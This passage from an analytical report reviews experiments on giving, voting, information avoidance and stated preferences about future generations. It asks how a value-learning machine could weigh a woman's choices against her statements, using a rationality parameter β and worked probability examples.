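This is the same step as going from the woman's small gift to a large decision. A shopper gives hens the same weight in the shop and the polling booth, and only the expected effect of her choice changes. If the explanation is right, a machine could estimate her concern for hens from her purchases, multiply it by the size of the market and correctly predict her vote. The machine would be wrong to conclude from the vote that she secretly cared far more about hens than her shopping suggested.

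The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Vukina and colleagues found a larger gap where cage-free eggs cost relatively more and a smaller one where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, as their model predicts. But almost any explanation predicts these patterns, since fewer people buy an expensive product and conservative voters were less likely to support the ban. A single statewide vote can't test the model's more distinctive prediction that the gap should grow with the number of people a ban covers.

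Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, reproduced the gap with real food and real money. Participants could buy a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg option for their group. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had just chosen the caged-egg option voted to ban it. So the gap isn't due only to votes from vegans and others who never buy caged eggs.

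In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reports that the gap was larger in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty, the opposite of what the explanation based on group size predicts. Ignorance seemed to explain some of the gap. But even when labels made the type of egg clear, the share voting for a ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the share of purchased snacks that were cage-free. Depending on the condition, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought none after a ban, which means that many voters or their neighbours weren't willing to pay the higher price.

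Bailey Norwood, who worked on the experiment, had offered two other explanations in Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013). One is that people sincerely want to treat animals better but fall short, as they do when trying to lose weight. A ban would then work like a binding pledge. The other is that people think as citizens when they vote and as individuals when they shop. If so, no single weight on animal welfare describes them, and the machine would have to decide which role to represent.

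People may also choose the cheap cookie because they aren't thinking about cages, and a question about banning caged eggs reminds them. An experimenter could test this by asking people to vote and then letting them choose a cookie again before any ban took effect. If they switched to the cage-free cookie, the reminder was probably enough. If they took the cheap cookie again, the binding rule must have mattered.

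The gap also appears outside the egg market. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk surveyed more than 3,500 people about animal welfare, hunger and similar problems. Lusk reports in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* that close to 20% said they would vote for laws to address a problem but would not donate money to address it. These choices were hypothetical.

### Speaking for the future and thinking about a legacy

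Some experimenters have tried to bring future people to mind. In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017), participants negotiated over options that differed in how much they left for later groups. They chose the sustainable option 60% of the time when one participant had to speak for an imaginary future generation, and 28% of the time when no one did. When someone had this role, the other members also said more in favour of that option, so the effect did not come only from the person playing it.

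In KUAS's *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)*, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of the researchers, says the idea began at a dinner in 2012, when someone pointed out that his mechanism for solving social dilemmas left out future generations. When he suggested adding an imaginary generation, another guest told him that the Iroquois considered important decisions from the point of view of people seven generations ahead.

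This result supports inattention as part of the explanation, but the effect is far smaller than we would expect if people gave the future enormous weight and merely forgot about it. A rise from 28% to 60% increases the log odds by 1.35. If a prompt raised the woman's log odds of giving by the same amount, her rate would go from 1% to just under 4%. If the gift were worth 50 units to her and she failed to give only through inattention, a prompt should make her give nearly every time. The comparison is rough because the noise in a group's negotiation may differ from the noise in her giving.

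Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber tried a different prompt in 2015. They asked about 300 Americans how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity. Those who had first written about how they wanted future generations to remember them gave about $3.30 on average, and the others about $2.30. This suggests that people have a motive that everyday choices don't always activate. But the experiment can't separate a wish for future people's admiration from concern for their welfare, the distinction Hanson drew. A person who wants a good reputation may have little reason to prefer helping a billion future people to helping a million.

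A much larger test, published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, was less encouraging. It compared eleven ways to increase support for action on climate change, with about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One method, writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later, increased support for climate policies by 2.6 points. Participants could also do a tedious number-spotting task that paid for real trees, but none of the eleven methods made them do more of it. The letters seem to have affected what people endorsed more than what they were willing to work for.

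Warnings of danger might also bring the future to mind. If the woman refuses because humanity seems safe, a credible threat should make her give more. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that such a threat could have the opposite effect. In their model, humanity faces a constant chance M of extinction each year. A family can replace members who die, but it can't protect itself against everyone dying at once. If its size is constant, it therefore multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by (1 − M)^t. If the family's estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1%, a benefit a century away falls from 90% of its full value to 37%. People who accept that extinction is likely would therefore become less patient and have less reason to invest in preventing it.

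This is a theoretical result, and it depends on the danger lasting forever. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at 1% about 100. A project that removes a ten-thousandth of this year's risk prevents ten times as much danger at the higher level but protects a future only a tenth as long, so its value is about the same. If the danger will pass in a few decades, the future beyond it remains long, and a warning that the risk is higher should make the project more attractive. If a machine warned the woman and her giving didn't change, it therefore couldn't conclude that she didn't care without information about how long she expected the danger to last.

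### Paying later

The weak-will account predicts that people will promise more than they give on the spot. Anna Breman tested this in *Give more tomorrow* (2011) with more than 1,100 monthly donors to a Swedish charity. Fundraisers asked some to increase their monthly gift immediately and others to commit to an increase starting two months later. The average increase was 32% higher in the second group.

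We can use the earlier formula to see how much weakness this implies. Suppose a chance to commit in advance raised the woman's rate of giving by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.32%. Her log odds of giving are k·wx − 5 if she pays now and k·wx − 5k if she commits to paying later. These equal −4.60 and −4.31, so 5(1 − k) is about 0.28 and k is about 94%. A gift would then be worth 0.43 units to her instead of 0.40. For a gift to be worth 50 units, her rate would have to rise to 59%, as in the earlier example.

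Breman's result therefore suggests a mild weakness of will that barely changes the machine's estimate. Most people may be weaker-willed than her donors, who were already giving every month. She also measured the size of their increases rather than how often people agreed to give, so the value of k is only illustrative.

James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia have suggested another reason why people agree to give later: saying yes may feel good immediately, while the payment is still to come. People in their experiments were also more willing to give when payment was due later. On this account, the higher rate of promising reflects the pleasure of agreeing at least as much as concern for the people who benefit. A machine that treated a promise as someone's true preference might spend that person's money to fulfil a wish that agreeing had already satisfied.

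Felix Kölle and Lukas Wenner (2023) found a similar pattern in work. Their participants divided tedious tasks between themselves and another person, and were more selfish when the work had to be done immediately than when they divided it in advance. So the pattern isn't limited to gifts of money, and people may often intend to be somewhat more generous than they turn out to be. But none of these studies found a gap nearly large enough for weakness of will to hide a value thousands of times larger than that of everyday goods.

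### Avoiding requests and information

Some experiments suggest that people often give when they would rather not have been asked. The woman's ten gifts may therefore not show that she cares even a little, although this report has so far counted them as evidence that she does.

In 2012 Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier published a study of door-to-door fundraising at more than 7,000 households near Chicago. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob with the time of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%, even though anyone who enjoyed giving could have used it to make sure they were home. Adding the box reduced giving by 28% to 42%, mostly by eliminating gifts of less than $10.

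DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was local, and $1.40 if it was in another state. We can add this discomfort, s, to the woman's formula:

$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5 - wx - s)}$$

Her record then shows only that wx + s is about 0.4. If refusing causes her 0.4 units of discomfort, she may not care about future people at all. Allowing for this discomfort lowers the machine's estimate of her concern, whereas the earlier allowances for doubt and weakness of will raised it. It also makes prompts harder to interpret, because an appeal that increases her giving may remind her of something she values or may only make refusing more unpleasant.

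The larger gifts were less affected, so some donors probably did want to help. A person might also dislike fundraisers at the door and support the charity in another way. But the households that avoided the visit had less reason to give than we would infer from simply counting donations.

James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman reported a similar result in *Avoiding the Ask* in 2017. They placed Salvation Army bell-ringers at one or both main entrances to a supermarket before Christmas. Some ringers were silent and others said "please give". The spoken request increased donations by more than half. But when shoppers could use another entrance, about a third of those who would have passed a speaking ringer avoided the request.

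Someone who felt nothing for the poor could have walked past. Andreoni and colleagues argue that people avoid the request because it arouses empathy that would lead them to give. These shoppers resemble Beth, who takes a longer route to avoid being tempted by the donut shop. If we count her detour as evidence that she prefers the café, we should count theirs as evidence that they prefer not to give. By that standard, they express their judgement when they refuse, and their gifts are lapses. If the woman avoids the street where a charity collects, she may be protecting herself from her own generosity, which is very different from forgetting about future people.

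People also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, people chose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1, and getting $5 each. When they knew both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. Others saw only their own payments. They were told that the stranger's payments might be unchanged or might be swapped, so that the $6 option gave the stranger $5 and the $5 option gave the stranger $1. They could find out which by clicking a button, for free, but 44% didn't. When the stranger's payments were unchanged, only 38% chose the equal split.

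No single weight on the stranger's money explains both results. Someone who gives up $1 so that a stranger gains $4 must value the stranger's dollar at more than 25 cents. She should want to know which situation she is in, because half the time she could use the information to make that trade. So at least 74% should have clicked and, when interests conflicted, chosen the equal split. The difference between 74% and 38% suggests that many people were fair in the first version because they didn't want to be knowingly unfair. The 38% who chose fairly even when they could have stayed ignorant are better evidence of concern for the stranger.

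The two original groups that matter most here each had fewer than 20 people, but later studies support the finding. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues combined experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. About 40% avoided the information, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could avoid it than when they received it automatically. Those who chose to look were about 7 points more likely to be generous than those who received it automatically, which suggests that less generous people tended not to look.

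This is a problem for the view that inattention hides a high weight on the future. Inattention can explain the behaviour of a woman who has never had the question put to her. It is a weaker explanation for one who could easily find out what her gifts would do and prefers not to. If she chooses not to know, the machine should treat that choice as evidence about her values. But she may be avoiding the information because she expects it to upset her, which would be odd if she didn't care at all. The experiments suggest that people often care less about others than their generous behaviour implies. They are weaker evidence that people don't care at all.

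### From the next group to the distant future

Helping is easier in the games about later groups than in the woman's situation. Players know what their restraint will achieve, so they have little reason to doubt that it will work. The beneficiaries are taking part in the same experiment, and the cost is small. In the online game with the 40-unit limit, keeping to a fair share cost a player 60 cents. The games can therefore show that people often help strangers who come later when the help is cheap and reliable, but not how much of the woman's reluctance comes from doubt.

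The size of the sacrifice mattered even within this small range. Hauser and colleagues also ran versions in which the pool refilled only if players took less. Each time they lowered the limit by 10 units, which reduced a fair share by 2 units, the chance that a group would save the pool fell by about 15 percentage points, even with voting. We can't extrapolate from this to a sacrifice of thousands of dollars, but it gives us no reason to expect people to give up almost any amount for the future.

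The number of people who would benefit seemed to matter less. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the chance of another group from 80% to 60%, the expected number of later groups fell from four to one and a half, but the chance of saving the pool fell by only about 9 percentage points. If concern rose in proportion to the number of beneficiaries, restraint would have been worth less than half as much to the players, so we might expect a larger drop. The players may have wanted to treat the next group fairly and given little thought to the ones after it. Voting could also have hidden some of the change, because a group's decision stays the same until its median voter changes her mind. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that concern levels off as the numbers grow. If it does, the machine can't simply multiply the woman's 0.4 units by a million.

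The results may extend to the distant future if people discount it because its inhabitants are strangers, and not because they live later. A stranger in Montpellier may then be a fair substitute for one in the year 4000, and the first player's choices in Bayle and colleagues' game would show that people value a euro for a future stranger at 20 cents or more of their own.

But people who valued every stranger's euro so highly would also give a large part of their income to charities that help the very poor, for whom a euro does far more good than for a visitor to a science festival. People rarely do this, as Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor observed. The players were probably following a local rule about fairness, which was easier because half the pool was an obvious share to leave, whereas the woman knows of no agreed share of her income that belongs to people in the year 4000.

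## How much weight people's own statements deserve

The machine could also ask the woman what she values. Her claim that future generations matter greatly to her is some evidence for the high-stakes hypothesis. The strength of this evidence depends on what people mean by such claims and on whether their answers are better evidence than their refusals.

### Judgements about human extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction would end humanity's future.

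Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tried a version of this comparison on 1,251 people in Britain. Their smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people, to make recovery more plausible. In the control group, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Of these, only 23% found extinction "uniquely bad", the paper's term for seeing a greater difference between 80% and 100% dying than between nobody and 80% dying. Other participants read one of four altered versions, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

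| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

If only deaths count, most of the control group were right, since a catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes four-fifths as many deaths as extinction. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so some people had apparently not thought about the lost future before it, which further supports inattention. The last version added that war, crime and depression would end, and its larger effect suggests that people care how good the future will be and not only whether there is one.

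But the answers show only which difference people think is greater. Someone who thinks it is slightly greater gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a million times greater, so even 77% is weak evidence for a high-stakes value hypothesis.

Schubert and colleagues also gave the control version to people whose main cause was reducing the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests some connection between what people say and what they do. However, they recruited these participants through a newsletter and online groups devoted to such causes, where the participants had probably already seen Parfit's argument.

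What people say they value also depends on how the question is asked. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. It is easy to agree that something should come first when the question doesn't mention what would have to come second. Ranking is closer to making a choice, and here it suggests that people give extinction a lower priority than the first result implies.

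The same surveys provide evidence about the explanations for the woman's refusals. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people neglect humanity's survival because they take it for granted. That figure may depend heavily on wording, since only 3% of people in an earlier study expected extinction within a hundred years. In the newer surveys, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk. But when rating how much different groups could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, people gave governments 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone with these views might support a government programme and still doubt that her twenty dollars would achieve anything.

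### Lives today and lives in five hundred years

For SoGive's *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today?*, 502 people in Britain said whether it was morally better to save one person today or a larger number who will exist 500 years from now. Only 18% consistently preferred saving one person today to saving a thousand in the future, and most preferred saving a million future people to saving one person today.

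Someone who prefers saving one life today to saving a thousand later counts a future life for less than a thousandth of a present one. But both lives belong to strangers, so the machine can't infer from her answer how she weighs either life against her own money. A woman who cared very little about any stranger could sincerely choose the million future people and then keep her twenty dollars.

People may also have doubted that the future lives would be saved. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) note that the future is uncertain and hypothetical as well as distant, so people who prefer to help others now don't necessarily think later lives matter less. One reader of the SoGive survey said that a charity offering to save 500 lives in 500 years for a small donation would surely be a scam. The survey asked which outcome was better, but people may not separate that question from whether to trust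 a charity.

On average, participants agreed that future people matter morally as much as people alive now, but they agreed slightly more strongly that we should give moral priority to people in need today. These views are compatible, but many people may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. The research group Rethink Priorities, which helped to run the survey, repeated both questions with a nationally representative sample of 500 people and again found more support for prioritising people in need today.

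In the follow-up, people could also say how many future lives they would have to improve for that to be better than improving 1,000 present lives. Among those aged 35 and over who gave a number, about 26% gave 1,000 or fewer. Taken literally, these answers mean that they valued a future life at least as highly as a present one. But older people were also more likely to put present people first no matter how many future people would benefit, so some of them probably misread the question.

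DM's *Longtermism summary* describes a pilot in which Rethink Priorities separately measured the view that people alive today matter more than future people and the belief that we can't do much to influence the distant future. Both helped to predict whether someone wanted the government to spend more on the long term. These attitudes correspond closely to a low weight w and a low credence p, and we can't distinguish the two from the woman's refusals alone. Asking her about each is a simple way to separate them, if she answers accurately.

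*Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, a preprint by Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), reports a study in which about 500 Americans placed each of the next 50 generations inside or outside their circle of moral concern. On average, their concern extended 28 generations into the future, which the researchers put at roughly 700 years in The Conversation (2026). The standard deviation was 21 generations, close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 50, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. The measure also doesn't capture how strong concern is before it reaches zero, so someone who would give up a cent for people in the year 2600 counts the same as someone who would give up everything.

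Another 500 guessed that their fellow Americans' concern would end after 21 generations. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much others care. If so, the woman may be too pessimistic about projects that need other people. But people may also have exaggerated their own concern, and they had nothing to gain by exaggerating a stranger's.

Results like these can vary a lot with the survey method. *Responsibility to future generations* reports European surveys in which the share of people who cited future generations as a reason to protect the environment ranged from 25% to 79%. In one survey, interviewers recorded whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, and in the other, people chose reasons from a list. Some surveys also influence people before asking for their opinions. A critic of *The long-term future*, a survey that found favourable attitudes, pointed out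 that participants had just read two passages arguing for that view.

### What people say they would pay

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. They measure it by asking people how much they would pay for something and comparing the answers with real payments.

*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which combined 462 observations from 87 studies, found that the amounts people said they would pay were about twice as high as real payments. The gap varies with what people are buying. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay for consumer goods by only 21% on average, but by more for expensive and specialist products. In a review of health studies, Kanya (2019) found that stated payments were 3.2 times real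 ones on average, but pooling the results statistically gave a ratio of 1.8. A few studies with very large gaps may have raised the simple average.

Suppose the woman says that a gift she knows will work is worth 50 units to her. Dividing this by two or three to correct for hypothetical bias gives 17 to 25 units, still more than 40 times what her choices suggest. So the usual amount of exaggeration can't explain the gap between her words and her behaviour. But she might exaggerate much more about distant strangers than about groceries, since she has never paid for anything like this and nobody can check her answer.

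In *Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving*, 1,650 Americans read about a fictional charity that ran refugee camps. They tended to be more generous when asked about a hypothetical future donation than about a real, immediate one. But the requests differed in timing as well as in whether the donation was real. Breman's Swedish donors were also more generous when they could pay later, even though their commitments were real. Some of the gap may therefore reflect weakness of will rather than empty talk.

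Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that several techniques reduce the bias. Researchers can warn people that they tend to exaggerate, tell them that their answers may affect a real decision, or ask afterwards how sure they are. A machine could easily do all three when it questions the woman. Telling her that her answer might affect a real decision would be especially natural, because the machine is going to spend her money.

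### Answers that hardly change with the numbers

The amounts people say they would pay are also a poor guide when they don't change with the size of the benefit, a problem known as scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds would otherwise die, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

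People said they would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. If the woman's concern for future people rose this slowly, a decision with a million times the effect of one gift would be worth about 0.5 units to her, rather than 400,000.

Critics objected that the survey also described the three losses of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. People who thought in percentages may have seen all three as small and answered sensibly.

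Coleman and colleagues found something similar with far higher stakes. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century to make preventing it society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among participants who had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5%.

The comparison with a city made people give more weight to the numbers, but far less than proportional concern would require. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so even someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should, on a proportional view, give extinction the same priority at a probability of about 0.01%. The lower threshold had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between extinction and five other issues. Coleman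 and colleagues gave another group 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences, and this had no detectable effect on how they divided resources either.

One explanation is that concern really levels off as the numbers grow, as it may have done in the games about later groups. Another is that people value each extra life but can't express this in dollars or percentages, so they answer according to how bad the event sounds. If so, the machine should ignore the size of the stated payment and use only its sign. The two explanations have opposite implications for large decisions, and flat survey answers are consistent with both.

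People may also care about something other than the total number of lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports unpublished research with 198 Britons, 69% of whom preferred a population of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. The larger population would live 24 times as many years in total. This preference could be scope insensitivity, but it could also be a considered view that longer lives are better than more lives. If the woman thinks this way, her concern for the future can be serious without growing in proportion to the number of people in it.

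### Choices as a yardstick for words

Studies of hypothetical bias usually treat real payments as the correct answer, so they can't show that payments are the better measure of what someone values. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* similarly acknowledges that it would be an oversimplification to consider the values people give in experiments with real payments "real". Someone who trusts choices more therefore can't cite these studies as proof that the machine should ignore what the woman says.

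Choices can be distorted as badly as words. In the pension plans that Beshears and colleagues described, automatic enrolment at least doubled membership, a change about as large as the typical gap between stated and real payments. The votes of California's egg buyers also conflict with their purchases, although both are real choices.

The errors often point in different directions. People have reasons to claim more concern than they feel, while defaults, doubts and inattention make them give less than they otherwise would. Assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the woman's words and her actions would not settle whether the machine should make the gift. When a gift is certain to work, the machine should make it only if it is worth more than 5 units, and the range runs from 0.4 to 50.

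### A separate β for statements

A more principled approach is to let one set of values explain both her words and her choices, with a different amount of noise for each. The approach that Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020 allows this, since answering a question is also a choice of what to say. If the machine asks the woman whether a gift is worth more to her than the money, we can write

$$P(\text{says yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta_s(5 - wx))}$$

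where β_s is the rationality parameter for her statements. The higher it is, the more her answer counts as evidence.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied what happens when a robot uses the wrong β (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). Earlier programs often used the same value, such as 1, for every kind of feedback, although answering a question may be much easier than demonstrating a task. They simulated people who gave a robot demonstrations, compared two routes, or stopped it along the way. They estimated β for each kind of feedback by first having the simulated people pursue goals that the robot already knew. When behaviour was very noisy, the robot learned much more about people's values with the estimated β than with the default, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

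They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. When someone makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot confidently rules them out. They recommend erring on the low side. That advice doesn't settle whether the machine should trust the woman's words or her choices, because a low β makes it give less weight to whichever one the β is applied to.

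Under Lerner's 2024 model, a person could have one β for talking about eggs and another for talking about the future. Pitis's point about the scale of utility applies to statements too. If we fix the scale by setting β for choices to 1, β_s measures how reliable a person's statements are compared with their choices.

### A verdict that depends on β

In the earlier case, a single habit, possibly picked up at random, settled all the woman's choices. Her record lowers the odds of the high-stakes hypothesis, on which a gift is worth 50 units, by a factor of about 200 relative to the view that she doesn't care. The machine starts with even odds between the two and has one other piece of evidence, her statement that a gift is worth more to her than the money. It can make a gift for her at a cost of 5 units.

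| β for her statement | How far the statement raises the odds | Probability of the high-stakes hypothesis | Average worth of a gift | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 times | 1.3% | 0.6 | Keeps the money |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 6% | 3 | Keeps the money |
| 1 | 150 times | 43% | 21 | Gives |
| 2 | 22,000 times | 99% | 50 | Gives |

When β is below about 0.6, the machine treats the woman as someone who talks generously and doesn't mean it. Above that, it concludes that she probably means it, or at least that the chance is high enough to justify a gift.

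If her refusals were separate decisions, her statements would hardly matter. Even with 1% of choices random, β_s would have to exceed 1,000 for one statement to offset 990 independent refusals. But counting each of her statements separately would give them too much weight, because she probably doesn't reconsider her opinion each time she repeats it. With β_s at only 0.1, ten independent statements would multiply the odds by about 15,000, enough to outweigh the habit.

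The machine could try to estimate β_s from everyday purchases, such as groceries. Suppose it asks her about 100 pairs of products that differ by 5 units and checks what she buys. If her answers match her purchases 95 times, β_s is about 0.59 and the machine keeps her money. With only two more matches, β_s is about 0.70 and the machine gives the money to help future generations.

This calibration also assumes that her purchases show what she values, so that every mismatch is an error in what she said. That is fairly safe for groceries, but people disagree about whether it holds for future generations. If the machine calibrated β_s on her gifts instead, it would find that she says a gift is worth more than the money but refuses to give 99% of the time. If it treated the refusals as correct, it would treat her statements as worthless evidence and infer that she doesn't care, whereas treating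 her statements as correct would make the refusals errors and lead it to infer that she does. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this circularity because they know the true goals during calibration, but nobody knows how much the woman truly cares about the future.

A low β is also a poor description of someone who exaggerates. It makes her answers random in both directions, whereas people who want to seem generous err in one direction. We can represent this by adding the approval she gets from a generous answer, b, to the value of the gift:

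$$P(\text{says yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta_s(5 - wx - b))}$$

If b is 5, a woman who doesn't care about future people at all still says yes half the time. A yes can then at most double the odds of the high-stakes hypothesis, however large β_s is. If b is larger, a yes counts for even less. The machine therefore can't infer how much she cares without information about how much she wants to impress it. More statements of the same kind wouldn't help, because speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it.

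We can reduce the circularity by testing whether statements predict what people do when the usual obstacles are absent. Researchers could ask many people how much the future matters to them, then give everyone good evidence that a gift works and remind them to consider giving. If those who had claimed to care gave much more often than the rest, that would be a reason to raise β_s for people like the woman, whereas if both groups gave equally rarely, that would be a reason to lower it. The test still judges statements by choices, but even someone who believes the woman cares would expect these choices to reflect such concern.
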